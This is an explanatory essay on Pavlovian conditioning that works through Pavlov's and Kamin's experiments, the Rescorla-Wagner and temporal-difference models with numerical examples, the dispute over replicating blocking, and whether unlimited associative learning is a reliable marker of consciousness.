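# Rescorla-Wagner and temporal-difference models of conditioning, and what they imply for unlimited associative learning

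## Conditioning, learning from error, and the question about consciousness

In classical conditioning, an animal learns to respond to one event because it has regularly come before another that matters to the animal. A dog that hears the same sound before each meal begins to salivate at the sound. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked out the basic methods and much of the vocabulary in the early twentieth century, and researchers have since run similar experiments on rats, rabbits, pigeons, goldfish, honeybees and people. Two short mathematical rules, the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 and the temporal-difference (TD) model of the 1980s, account for many of the results. In both, learning depends on prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner predicted from past experience.

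Conditioning also figures in the study of consciousness. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have argued that an especially open-ended kind of associative learning is a sign that an animal has experiences. A short computer program can do some of what they describe, which raises the question of whether the program might have experiences too or whether this kind of learning is an unreliable sign of them.

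### A dog and a metronome

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) described a dog he used in lecture demonstrations. Minor surgery had moved the opening of one of its salivary ducts to the outside skin, so that an experimenter could collect and measure the saliva. In the research itself, even a footstep in the corridor or a blink could act as a stimulus and spoil a result. Pavlov therefore had a special building put up in Petrograd, with a trench around it and soundproof rooms, where the experimenter sat in a separate compartment from the dog.

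Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate within one or two seconds, without any training. This makes food an unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal from the start. The sound of a metronome ordinarily has nothing to do with food. On several occasions Pavlov's team sounded the metronome and immediately fed the dog, and after that the metronome alone made the dog salivate. Saliva began to flow 9 seconds into the sound, and the dog produced 11 drops in 45 seconds while it turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. The metronome had become a conditioned stimulus (CS), an initially neutral event that comes to predict something important, and salivating at it was the conditioned response. Acquisition is the stage in which this response appears and grows.

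Conditioning depends heavily on the order of events. Krestovnikov, one of Pavlov's colleagues, put acid into a dog's mouth and followed it 5 to 10 seconds later with the smell of vanillin. After 427 pairings, the smell still did not produce saliva. When he reversed the order and used a different smell, 20 pairings were enough. With food as the US, a buzzer that came first became an effective signal after a single pairing. These results suggest that the animal learns about an event that signals another, and that closeness in time alone is not enough.

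Later in the same course of lectures, Pavlov sounded the metronome for the conditioned dog without giving it food. He did this for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, until the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and produced only 3 drops. This weakening of the response when the CS occurs without the US is called extinction. Twenty-three minutes after this partial extinction, with no food in between, he sounded the metronome again, and the dog began to salivate after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops. Pavlov took this partial recovery as evidence that extinction suppresses what the animal has learned rather than destroying it.

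### Controls and timing

Modern experiments often measure a faster response than salivation. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) held the heads of 16 mice still while the animals ran on a wheel. They flashed a blue light for 50 milliseconds, waited 250 milliseconds and then blew a 20-millisecond puff of air at one eye. Mice close the eye at the puff without any training, and the experiment tested whether they would learn to close it at the light. Each session had 60 trials, and on every fifth trial the light came without the puff, to show the learned response by itself. Within 12 sessions, 12 of the 16 mice reached the criterion of closing the eye before the puff on more than half of the trials. Before training, the mice had blinked spontaneously on 5 per cent of trials or fewer. The learned closure peaked at a median of 297 milliseconds after the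 light came on, just before the puff was due at 300.

Eight other mice received lights and puffs that were never paired, and each mouse closed its eyes at the light on under 5 per cent of trials in every session. Repeated stimulation can make an animal jumpy, and without a never-paired group an experimenter cannot tell jumpiness from learning.

This is trace conditioning, in which the CS ends before the US begins. Here the gap between light and puff is a quarter of a second. Delay conditioning has no gap, and in Siegel and colleagues' delay version the light stayed on until the puff ended. Pavlov at first listed overlap between the two stimuli as a basic requirement, but a lecture later he described dogs that had learned across an empty interval of a minute.

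Longer gaps generally make learning harder. Four of eight mice learned with a gap of 350 milliseconds, and three of eight with 450. Rats show the same tendency over much longer intervals. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Encodes the Trace Period during Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* (2025) reports that rats responded more to a five-second sound when food came 5 seconds after it ended than when food came 55 seconds after.

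In blocking, an animal learns little about a new stimulus when it occurs together with one that already predicts the outcome. If a rabbit has learned that a tone comes before a puff of air, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before each puff, the rabbit will respond little to the light alone. In second-order conditioning, a stimulus comes to produce a response because it is paired with an already trained CS, even though it never comes before the US. Pavlov's colleague Frolov showed a dog a black square shortly before the metronome and gave no food. The square had drawn no saliva before these pairings, but by its tenth showing it drew five and a half drops.

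### What it means for a model to reproduce a result

A model of conditioning takes the schedule of an experiment (which stimuli occurred, when, and with what outcome) and computes a number for each stimulus, called its associative strength or value and usually written V. Modellers typically assume only that a higher V goes with more responding, so they can compare the ordering of the groups and the shape of the curve with the animals' results, but not exact counts of drops or blinks. To match the eyeblink experiment, the light's V would have to rise over sessions and then level off, end higher for the short gap than for the longer ones, and stay near zero in the never-paired group, but the model would not be expected to produce the figure of 12 mice out of 16.

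This is a loose standard, and a modeller who may choose new parameters for every experiment can match almost any result. One remedy is to agree the rules in advance. In their introduction to the *Special Issue on Computational Models of Classical Conditioning*, Alonso and Schmajuk (2012) report that they required contributors to test their models on the same agreed list of phenomena, keep parameters fixed across all simulations, and make the simulations available to others.

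Models also tend to reproduce only part of a phenomenon. A model that stores one number for the metronome and lowers it each time the metronome sounds without food will reproduce the falling curve of extinction. But it can't explain the dog's recovery after a 23-minute pause, because nothing in the model raises the number during the pause. Such partial failure is normal. Balkenius and Morén (1998), in *Computational Models of Classical Conditioning*, simulated five models, including the TD model, on a set of simple learning situations and found that every one had trouble with some of the animal data.

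Even when a model's output closely matches an animal's behavior, the match does not establish that the same process goes on inside the animal, since two models that work quite differently can produce the same curve. The history of the Rescorla-Wagner rule is a reminder of this. Sutton and Barto point out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that the engineers Widrow and Hoff had already described the same learning rule as a procedure for training artificial networks.

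### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka are interested in consciousness in its most basic sense, in which it feels like something to be a given animal. No theory of it is generally accepted, so they looked for a way to study its origin without one and borrowed a method from research on the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities (metabolism, a boundary, reproduction and so on) that together are enough for it. Some of them proposed that one property, unlimited heredity, could not have arisen without living systems that had all of those capacities. Evidence of unlimited heredity is therefore evidence that the transition to life is complete, and Ginsburg and Jablonka call such a property a transition marker.

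Their marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning (UAL). "Unlimited" means that the possible associations are so many that no animal could form them all in a lifetime. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that separate it from more limited kinds of learning:

- Compound stimuli. The CS can be a pattern of several features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
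- Novel stimuli. The CS can be something that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never associated with a US or with reward.
- Second-order conditioning. One CS can support learning about another, so that the animal builds up long chains of links between stimuli and actions.
- Trace conditioning. The animal can learn about a stimulus that has already gone by the time the US arrives.
- Flexible, easily rewritable value. When the worth of a stimulus or an action changes, the animal adapts quickly. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the US less desirable after training and looks for an immediate change in the response to the CS.

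The list has grown since Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) gave only three conditions, namely compound stimuli, novelty and second-order conditioning, in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*. Their test for compounds was also stricter, requiring the animal to respond to the combination and not to its parts. The sea slug *Aplysia* does not meet these conditions, because it can only adjust the strength of its existing reflex connections. Neither does the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which seems to link each feature of a compound to the outcome separately. An animal's or program's score therefore depends partly on which version of the definition one uses.

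The claim based on this list is that UAL, in a living organism, requires mechanisms that together suffice for conscious experience. Birch and colleagues conjecture on this basis that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are conscious. An animal that lacks UAL may still have experiences, and the framework does not settle whether it does.

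Blocking is on neither version of the list. Bronfman and colleagues discuss it, together with prediction error, as part of associative learning in general, including the limited kind, and they say that peripheral circuits can carry it out. Reproducing blocking is therefore not direct evidence that a program has UAL. It is indirectly relevant because, on their account, the coding of compound stimuli also depends on prediction error, but a great many simple learners use prediction error too.

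### The puzzle

The other phenomena are harder to dismiss. The TD model takes a few lines of code, yet it produces second-order conditioning without any special provision for it, and with a fading record of recent stimuli it can learn across a gap between a stimulus and its outcome. If UAL is evidence of consciousness, and such a simple program shows several of its features, then either the program is a candidate for consciousness or UAL needs some qualification as a marker.

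Few people will want to call the code a candidate for consciousness, since it consists of stored numbers and the arithmetic for changing them. Ginsburg, Jablonka and their co-authors treat unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness only when it evolved in living organisms.

One might also reply that a system needs all five features to count, not just several. That is fair, but the evidence from animals is piecemeal too. In 2020 Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli, even in rats or pigeons. They infer the complete package from evidence for its parts, because they think the five features form a natural cluster and depend on one another in realistic conditions. If they are right about the cluster, that inference is reasonable for a bee, but not for software, because a programmer can include one feature without the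 other four.

A second worry remains even if the marker is restricted to evolved organisms. The argument for UAL as a marker assumes that its features need complex machinery. Learning across a gap, for example, is supposed to require a way of integrating information over time. If one fading number can bridge the gap in a program, it is less obvious that a bee needs anything more elaborate, and the argument about the bee loses some of its support whatever one decides about the program. How much it loses depends on whether the stimulus was really new to the program or the programmer had already set aside an input for it, and on whether the memory that spans the gap was learned or built in by the programmer.

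## Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner model

Early theories of conditioning assumed that an animal would associate a CS with a US if the two occurred together often enough. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin repeatedly paired a light with an electric shock and found that, under certain conditions, rats learned almost nothing about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built their 1972 model to account for this result and several related ones.

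### Kamin's experiments

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) measured fear by how much it reduced hungry rats' bar pressing for food. After ten hours of practice, the rats pressed at a steady rate. Kamin then added four trials to each daily session. On each trial, a conditioned stimulus (CS), which was a noise, a light or both, came on for three minutes, and a half-second shock followed. Kamin divided the number of presses during the CS by the total for the CS and the three minutes before it. This suppression ratio is .50 when the CS makes no difference and 0 when the rat stops pressing altogether.

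Kamin gave rats eight trials of light and noise together. When he later tested them with the light alone, their median ratio was .05, showing strong fear of the light. Other rats had 16 trials with the noise alone before the same eight combined trials, and their ratio to the light was .45. Rats that had 24 noise trials and first encountered the light at the test scored .44. The pretrained rats had apparently learned nothing about the light from its eight pairings with shock. In Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, training with the light first likewise kept rats from learning about the noise.

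Kamin first thought that the pretrained rats were paying too much attention to the noise to notice the light. Their behavior on the first combined trial ruled this out. Among 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first trial with both noise and light, before the shock on that trial could have taught them anything. Kamin then proposed that a shock produces learning only when it surprises the animal, and the noise had already made the shock predictable.

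If so, a new surprise should restore learning. Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, and the rats became afraid of the light (.14). The stronger shock alone did not explain this, because rats given it from the beginning still showed a good deal of blocking (.36). An extra shock five seconds after the usual one also helped rats learn about the light, although it did not speed up conditioning in untrained rats.

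### The rule

Rescorla and Wagner expressed surprise as a subtraction. After each trial, the model changes the associative strength V of every stimulus that was present by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in strength. α is the salience of the stimulus, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a loud noise than for a faint one. β is a learning rate that depends on the US. λ is the total strength that the US can support, and it is zero on a trial without the US. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present on the trial, so the bracketed term is the prediction error. V does not change for absent stimuli.

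If αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1, and stimulus A is trained alone, V rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial. The error is now 0.8, so the second trial adds 0.16 and brings V to 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so V = 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n trials, or about 0.99 after 20.

A new stimulus, X, then appears together with A for ten trials. On the first trial their summed associative strength is already 0.99, so the error is about 0.01 and X gains about 0.002. A gains the same amount, the error shrinks by two-fifths on each trial, and X finishes at about 0.006. In a group without pretraining, the error starts at 1, A and X rise together, and X finishes at about 0.50.

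The same arithmetic works with Kamin's trial numbers. The table uses λ = 1 for the ordinary shock and an arbitrary λ = 2 for the strong one.

| Training before the test | Median ratio to the light | Calculated V of the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise + light × 8 | .05 | 0.49 |
| Noise × 16, then noise + light × 8 with a stronger shock | .14 | 0.51 |
| Noise + light × 8, then noise × 16 | .25 | 0.49 |
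| Noise × 4, then noise + light × 8 | .26 | 0.20 |
| Noise × 8, then noise + light × 8, strong shock throughout | .36 | 0.16 |
| Noise × 16, then noise + light × 8 | .45 | 0.01 |
| Noise × 16, then noise + light × 24 | .45 | 0.01 |
| Noise × 24 | .44 | 0 |

The predicted order of the groups agrees well with the rats' results, except in the third row. The rats in that row were tested four days after their last light trial, and Kamin's control groups indicated that this delay explained their weaker fear. The rule has no term for forgetting. It also doesn't account for the first combined trial, because adding a light with V = 0 doesn't change the sum or the predicted fear.

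### What else follows from the sum

Older rules used a separate error, λ − V, for each stimulus. The Rescorla-Wagner rule uses one error for all the stimuli present, which leads to competition between them and to several other effects.

The simplest is overshadowing, in which a stimulus gains less associative strength when trained together with another stimulus than when trained alone. In the example above, X ended at 0.50 without pretraining, though it would have approached 1 alone. If the two stimuli differ in salience, they divide λ in proportion to their α values, so a light with three times the salience of a noise would end at 0.75 and the noise at 0.25. Kamin combined the light with a quiet 50-decibel noise, and after eight trials the ratios were .03 for the light and .42 for the noise.

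But with the 4-milliampere shock, this overshadowing disappeared and both stimuli stopped the rats from pressing. Changing β can't produce that result, because β multiplies both gains equally. A modeller has to assume that the strong shock raises λ enough for even the noise's small share to stop a rat from pressing. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), discussing how much such effects depend on the procedure, note that overshadowing can also fade with extended training. Under the rule, however, each stimulus's share is permanent once the error reaches zero.

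The model also predicts a less obvious effect, overexpectation. If A and X are trained separately for 20 trials each, both reach a strength of 0.99. When they are then presented together with the same US, the sum is 1.98 and the error is −0.98, so both lose strength until each is near 0.50, even though the US has followed on every trial. In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto counts overexpectation among the phenomena that models of this kind predicted before anyone had observed them. Rescorla reported it in 1970.

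A stimulus can also acquire a negative V. Suppose food follows A when A comes alone, but never when A comes with X. The error reaches zero on both kinds of trial only if V is 1 for A and −1 for X, so that the two add up to 0 when A and X come together. X is then a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that the expected US will not come. Experimenters test for this by adding X to another CS and seeing whether the response weakens.

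The rule can also explain why a tone acquires little strength when shocks are just as common without it. To do this, the modeller has to count the experimental chamber as a stimulus that is always present. The chamber then comes to predict the shocks, leaving little associative strength for the tone to gain.

### Why any linear unit will block

A linear unit is about the simplest component of an artificial neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let the input xᵢ be 1 when stimulus i is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the weight be Vᵢ. The unit's output is then ΣVᵢxᵢ, and its squared error on a trial is

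E = ½(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)²

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces E fastest. The slope of E with respect to Vᵢ is −(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)xᵢ, so a step of size η downhill is

ΔVᵢ = η(λ − ΣVᵢxᵢ)xᵢ

With η = αβ this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which is also the Widrow-Hoff rule, known to engineers as the least-mean-squares rule. In *Statistical Models of Conditioning*, Dayan and Long derive it differently, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the stimuli plus random noise and looking for the weights that make the observed rewards most probable.

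Any linear unit trained this way will show blocking, whatever its purpose. Once training with A has reduced the error to zero, the slope is also zero, so X's weight does not change. The unit needs no attention, and no memory of earlier trials beyond its weights. But the modeller supplies a separate input for each stimulus and divides experience into trials.

Blocking also occurs in animals with very simple nervous systems, including the worm *C. elegans*, which does not meet Bronfman and colleagues' conditions for unlimited associative learning. *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans* (2019) reports that worms previously trained with a salt showed no sign of having learned about an odour presented together with it. The study attributes this to a failure of recall, not storage. If that is right, the worms did learn about the odour, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule correctly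 predicts their behaviour but wrongly explains it as a failure to learn.

### Where the rule fails

Miller, Barnet and Grahame reviewed the model's successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* (1995). Several of the failures are easy to derive from the equation.

In latent inhibition, an animal that has often heard a tone with no consequence learns slowly when the tone later begins to signal food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this, because V and λ are both 0 during the early exposures, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. A modeller could lower α by hand, but the rule does not do so. Dayan and Long describe a rival family of theories, including those of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall, in which α changes with experience. In these theories, blocking occurs because the added stimulus predicts nothing new and so loses α.

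Some of Kamin's data fit that account. After 16 noise trials, he gave one group a single combined trial and another group eight, and then trained both with the light alone. The two groups learned about the light equally fast (a median ratio of .28 over four trials) and faster than rats with no combined trials (.38). Whatever they had learned about the light during the combined trials came from the first one, and Kamin concluded that the rats might have stopped perceiving the light after that.

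The rule also misses spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response that Pavlov saw in his dog, because V changes only on trials.

The model also predicts that an inhibitor will wear off if it is repeatedly presented alone, without the US, but in experiments this generally does not happen. If the inhibitor starts at V = −1, the error on the first trial is 0 − (−1) = 1, so V rises to −0.8 after that trial and almost to 0 after 20.

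The rule also treats a trial as a single moment. It gives the same V whether the gap between light and air puff is a quarter of a second or ten seconds, and whether the CS comes before or after the US. For a related reason, it doesn't predict second-order conditioning. It also can't account for learning that a combination of stimuli predicts a different outcome from its parts.

Dayan and Long consider another result, which they call downwards unblocking, especially damaging to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Holland trained animals with a light followed by two rewards a few seconds apart, then added a tone and left out the second reward. The animals now got less reward than the light had led them to expect, so the rule predicts that the tone will become an inhibitor. But when the interval between the two rewards was long, the animals learned that the tone predicted reward. Dayan and Long reproduced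 this by giving each stimulus a reliability as well as a strength, and letting the surprise of the missing reward make the tone easier to learn about.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The Rescorla-Wagner rule stores one number per stimulus and treats it the same way after one trial as after a thousand. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, also stores how uncertain each number is. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) describes the Kalman filter as a Bayesian extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model, an extension Dayan and Kakade had explored earlier.

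For a single stimulus, the Kalman filter updates V to V + k(λ − V). The learning rate is k = s/(s + σ²), where s is the variance of the learner's estimate of V and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. Each observation lowers s. When several stimuli are present, the error is λ − ΣV, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model. The filter also stores a covariance for each pair of stimuli, which describes how the errors in their two estimates vary together.

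Latent inhibition follows from this. Gershman starts with s = 1 and σ² = 1. With these values, and without the slow drift in V that his version also allows, a new tone has k = 1/2, so its first pairing with food raises V from 0 to 0.5. Each exposure to the tone without food makes the learner more certain that the tone doesn't predict food. After ten such exposures, s has fallen to 1/11 and k to 1/12, so the first pairing raises V only to 0.08.

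The covariance accounts for backward blocking, which Gershman calls a notorious difficulty for the older models. Backward blocking reverses the order of Kamin's experiment. A and X are presented together first, then A is presented alone, and the response to X falls. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this because it does not change the value of X while X is absent. In the filter, ten trials of A with X bring both values to 0.48 and leave a negative covariance between them, because the learner is more certain of their total than of how it divides between A and X. Evidence that A is worth more therefore implies that X is worth less, and ten trials of A alone raise A to 0.92 and lower X to 0.08.

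This may be an overcorrection. Without drift, the filter reaches the same values in either order, but Kamin's rats feared the light more when the noise training came second (.25 against .45). After 16 trials of A and eight of A with X, the filter puts X at 0.05, and 16 further trials of A without the US would raise it to 0.45. Kamin reported that blocking persisted when he extinguished the response to the first stimulus after the combined trials. Later results conflict. In 1999 Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported recovery from blocking after this treatment, and Holland reported none.

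The filter does not fix the other failures. A pause increases its uncertainty about V but does not change its best estimate, so it does not predict spontaneous recovery. The strength of an inhibitor presented alone still drifts towards zero, only more slowly. As Gershman says, the filter also still works trial by trial and cannot deal with the timing of events within a trial.

### How easy is blocking to obtain?

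Kamin called blocking "robust, and easily reproducible", and by his count the wider program had used more than 1,000 rats. Almost 50 years later, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments on mice and rats that all failed to show it. These were essentially all the animal studies of blocking that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004. Reporting them all matters because publishing only successes gives a misleading picture.

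In Kamin's basic comparison, the control rats had no training before the combined trials. They had therefore received fewer shocks than the pretrained rats, and may have learned more about the light simply because shock was still new to them. Kamin's reverse-order group did receive the same total number of shocks, but this does not rule out that rats learn less from a familiar shock. Maes and colleagues used stricter control groups, which they trained with a different stimulus, B, before the combined trials.

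None of the 15 experiments showed a significant difference. The last, a preregistered replication of a published study, used 60 rats and had an estimated chance of over 90 per cent of detecting an effect of the published size. Together, the results were between seven and eight times more probable without blocking than with it.

These experiments have weaknesses too. In the preregistered study, neither group responded to X at the test, so pretraining could hardly have lowered the response further. Two other experiments had the same problem, although leaving out all three barely changed the overall result. Four experiments had only four rats in each group. Maes and colleagues estimated that even these groups were large enough, but they based this on published effect sizes, which are probably too high if failures tend to go unpublished.

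Soto replied that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments A and X were both sounds, and several newer models predict weaker blocking when the stimuli are alike. The Rescorla-Wagner rule assumes that all of A's strength carries over to the combination of A and X, but only part of that strength carries over if an animal hears two similar sounds together as something new. If 60 per cent carried over, the error at the start of the combined trials would be 0.4 instead of 0.01, so X could gain much more strength. Soto also set aside the three experiments with too little responding. That left two failures, both in mice, and Soto suggested that the tones in those experiments were too salient for a light to block.

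In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that the models Soto cited predict no blocking only under extreme assumptions, and give no way of telling beforehand when these apply. Many published studies had found blocking with two sounds. In the five experiments of this kind where they had recorded responses during training, the animals showed no significant drop in responding when X first joined A. This is fairly strong evidence against Soto's explanation, since a partial carry-over should have produced such a drop. Maes and colleagues accepted that differences in salience might explain some of the failures.

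They also knew of no rodent study that had directly compared blocking with similar and dissimilar stimuli. Work on bees suggested that similarity made little difference. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, again took the other side, and blamed the salience of the stimuli, the use of several test trials and the reliance on one type of control group. Some laboratories still obtain the effect. *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* (2018) reports blocking in rats in one experiment and in a follow-up with only eight animals.

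The dispute affects how strongly reproducing blocking supports a model. When A is fully trained and X has a separate input, the Rescorla-Wagner rule always produces almost complete blocking, but in most of Maes and colleagues' experiments the animals learned about X whether or not A already predicted the outcome. A model with adjustable carry-over could match both the experiments that found blocking and those that didn't, but this would test the model only if the carry-over were measured separately, for example from the response on the first combined trial.

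## Second-order conditioning and the temporal-difference model

In Frolov's experiment, a dog came to salivate at a black square because the square appeared shortly before a metronome that had earlier signalled food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts instead that the dog should learn to treat the square as a sign that food is not coming. Suppose the metronome (A) starts with a strength of 1 and the square (B) with a strength of 0. No food comes when they are presented together, so λ is 0 and the error on the first trial is 0 − (1 + 0) = −1. With αβ = 0.2, each stimulus loses 0.2, which leaves A at 0.8 and B at −0.2. The second trial takes them to 0.68 and −0.32, and they settle at 0.5 and −0.5, where the error is zero.

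Animals do sometimes learn this, and B is then a conditioned inhibitor. But the rule cannot take into account that the square came first. The temporal-difference (TD) model, which Sutton and Barto presented in 1987, divides a trial into short time steps and learns at each step.

### The equations

Let r be a signal that is 1 while the US is present and 0 otherwise. An animal might try to predict the total of r over the rest of the trial. Sutton and Barto rejected this for two reasons. Animals generally do not know where the experimenter's trials begin and end, and they learn less about a CS when the US comes later. The model therefore predicts a sum over the whole future, in which later rewards count for less:

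V(t) = r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …

Because the future is uncertain, V(t) is the expected value of this sum. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, food at the next moment adds 1 to the sum, food one moment later adds 0.9, and food a moment after that adds 0.81.

A learner would have to wait indefinitely to observe the whole sum, but there is a shortcut. Everything after the first term equals γ times the sum that starts one moment later, so

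V(t) = r(t+1) + γV(t+1)

If the predictions are right, this holds between every pair of successive moments. The amount by which it fails is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives on the step from now to next. V(now) and r + γV(next) estimate the same quantity, but the second does so one step later, using newer information. The model therefore moves the earlier estimate towards the later one, so it can learn before the US arrives, or when no US arrives at all.

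As in the Rescorla-Wagner model, the prediction at any moment is the sum of the strengths of the stimuli then present. The strength of each stimulus i changes by

ΔVᵢ = ηδeᵢ

where η is the learning rate and eᵢ is the eligibility trace, a fading record of when the stimulus was present. At each moment the trace keeps a fraction d of its previous level and gains 1 − d if the stimulus is there. With d = 0.8, a stimulus that lasts one moment leaves a trace of 0.2, then 0.16, then 0.13, and an error at any of those moments changes its strength in proportion. With d = 0, an error changes only the stimuli present at that moment.

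The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a special case of the TD model in which d is 0, all the stimuli on a trial occupy the same single moment, and the US comes at the next moment with nothing after it. V(next) is then 0, so δ = r − ΣV, which is the Rescorla-Wagner error with r in place of λ. Setting γ to 0 gives the same error whatever comes next. The TD model therefore also produces complete blocking if the first stimulus is fully trained and the added one starts and ends with it.

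The TD model treats the US differently from Sutton and Barto's 1981 model. In the earlier model, the learning signal was the change in total output from one moment to the next, and the US counted as part of the output, so the end of a shock lowered the output as much as its beginning had raised it. Moore and colleagues found that if the shock was short and the CS ended with it, as in ordinary delay conditioning, the CS never gained any positive strength. In the TD model, the US enters separately as r and reinforces for as long as it lasts, but a trained CS still reinforces mainly at its onset.

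Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an inhibitor wrongly loses its strength when it is presented alone. To fix this in their model, Sutton and Barto stopped the total prediction from going below zero. An inhibitor at −1 then yields a prediction of 0 and an error of 0, so it keeps its strength. This limit doesn't follow from the idea of predicting a discounted sum, and it would also fix the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

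### B followed by an unrewarded A

Suppose that B now fills one moment and A the next, with no food afterwards, and that γ = 0.9, η = 0.2 and d = 0. A starts at 1 and B at 0. When A follows B, no reward has arrived but the prediction has risen from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and B rises to 0.18. When A ends and nothing follows, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and A falls to 0.8.

On the second trial, A's value has fallen to 0.8 and B's has risen to 0.18, so the error at the start of A is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.54. This raises B's value to 0.29. The table shows the rest of the calculation alongside the Rescorla-Wagner prediction for B.

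| Pairings of B with A | V(A), TD | V(B), TD | V(B), Rescorla-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.50 |

V(B) rises as long as 0.9 × V(A) is greater than V(B). The two are equal on the fifth trial, and from then on pairing B with A lowers V(B). The learning rate mostly affects when V(B) peaks. If η is 0.05, it peaks on trials 19 and 20 at 0.34. Sutton and Barto obtained the same rise and fall in a simulation with longer stimuli and an eligibility trace, and reported that animals show it too.

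Data from pigeons allow a closer comparison. Hungry pigeons will peck at a lighted disc that regularly comes before grain, even though pecking does not earn them food. Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977) used this behavior in *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck*. They first gave the birds 20 sessions in which a white light came before grain. In later sessions, a blue light came before the white one ten times, with no grain. These sessions alternated with more sessions of white light and grain.

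The birds first pecked the blue light after an average of 10 pairings with the white light, and they had first pecked the white light after 11 pairings with grain. The TD model also gives similar speeds, since a new stimulus gains 0.18 on its first pairing with a fully trained CS and 0.20 on its first pairing with a US. Birds did not come to peck the blue light if they saw the two lights at unrelated times, or if white and grain had been unrelated.

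The fall appeared when the experimenters gave 30 pairings in a session. Pecking at both lights was strong for about the first ten pairings and then declined. Rashotte and colleagues suspected that inhibition might have built up during the session. The TD model can explain the decline by extinction of the white light alone. The birds got grain after the white light on alternate days, so its value would recover in time for the next session.

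Three of the 22 birds given the paired procedure behaved differently. They pecked little or not at all at the blue light. Over the sessions they also pecked less at the white light when it followed the blue one, although they still pecked it strongly in the sessions with grain. This is close to the Rescorla-Wagner prediction, but Rashotte and colleagues did not run the tests that would show whether blue had become an inhibitor. They left these birds out of their group averages, so a model that matches the averages does not account for these three.

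### Extinguishing the first stimulus

In the worked example, B gains its value from A, but the model stores the two values separately and does not record that B leads to A. If the experimenter stops the pairings when B's value is 0.37 and then presents A alone until A's value is zero, B's value stays at 0.37, because the model updates only the values of stimuli that are present or were recently present. The animal should therefore still respond to B after it has stopped responding to A.

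Rizley and Rescorla (1972), in *Associations in second-order conditioning and sensory preconditioning*, ran this test on rats. Extinguishing the first stimulus had no effect on the response to the second. If the second stimulus had worked by bringing the first to mind, the response to it should have weakened too. They concluded that second-order conditioning links a stimulus to a response, according to the University of Alberta's *Study 5* (1997), a handout for a laboratory course. The TD model stores a prediction of reward rather than a response, but it predicts the same result for this experiment.

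Pigeons gave the opposite result. After second-order training, Rashotte and colleagues extinguished responding to the white light in one group by presenting it without grain. In another group they presented white light and grain at unrelated times, which also abolished pecking at the light but still gave the birds grain. A third group continued to get grain after the white light. Before these treatments, all three groups had pecked at blue on about 80 per cent of its presentations. Afterwards, the two groups that had stopped pecking at white pecked at blue equally little, and much less than the third group.

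Extinction of one light might have spread to the other because the two were alike, so Rashotte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tone as the first stimulus. The tone signalled that ten pecks would earn grain. After extinction of the tone, birds pecked at the blue light on 24 per cent of its presentations, compared with 60 per cent for birds whose tone still led to grain. When the first stimulus was a light, birds pecked on 8 per cent of presentations after extinction.

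The TD model cannot produce this drop, because the blue light was absent while the white light was being extinguished. A learner that stored "blue leads to white" and "white leads to grain" as separate facts could do so. But such a learner should also recover its response to blue once white is paired with grain again, and this did not clearly happen. After two more sessions of white light with grain, the birds pecked at white as much as ever, but the increase in their pecking at blue was not significant. Rashotte and colleagues suggested that the unrewarded test had itself partly extinguished the response to blue, and that the passage of time might have contributed.

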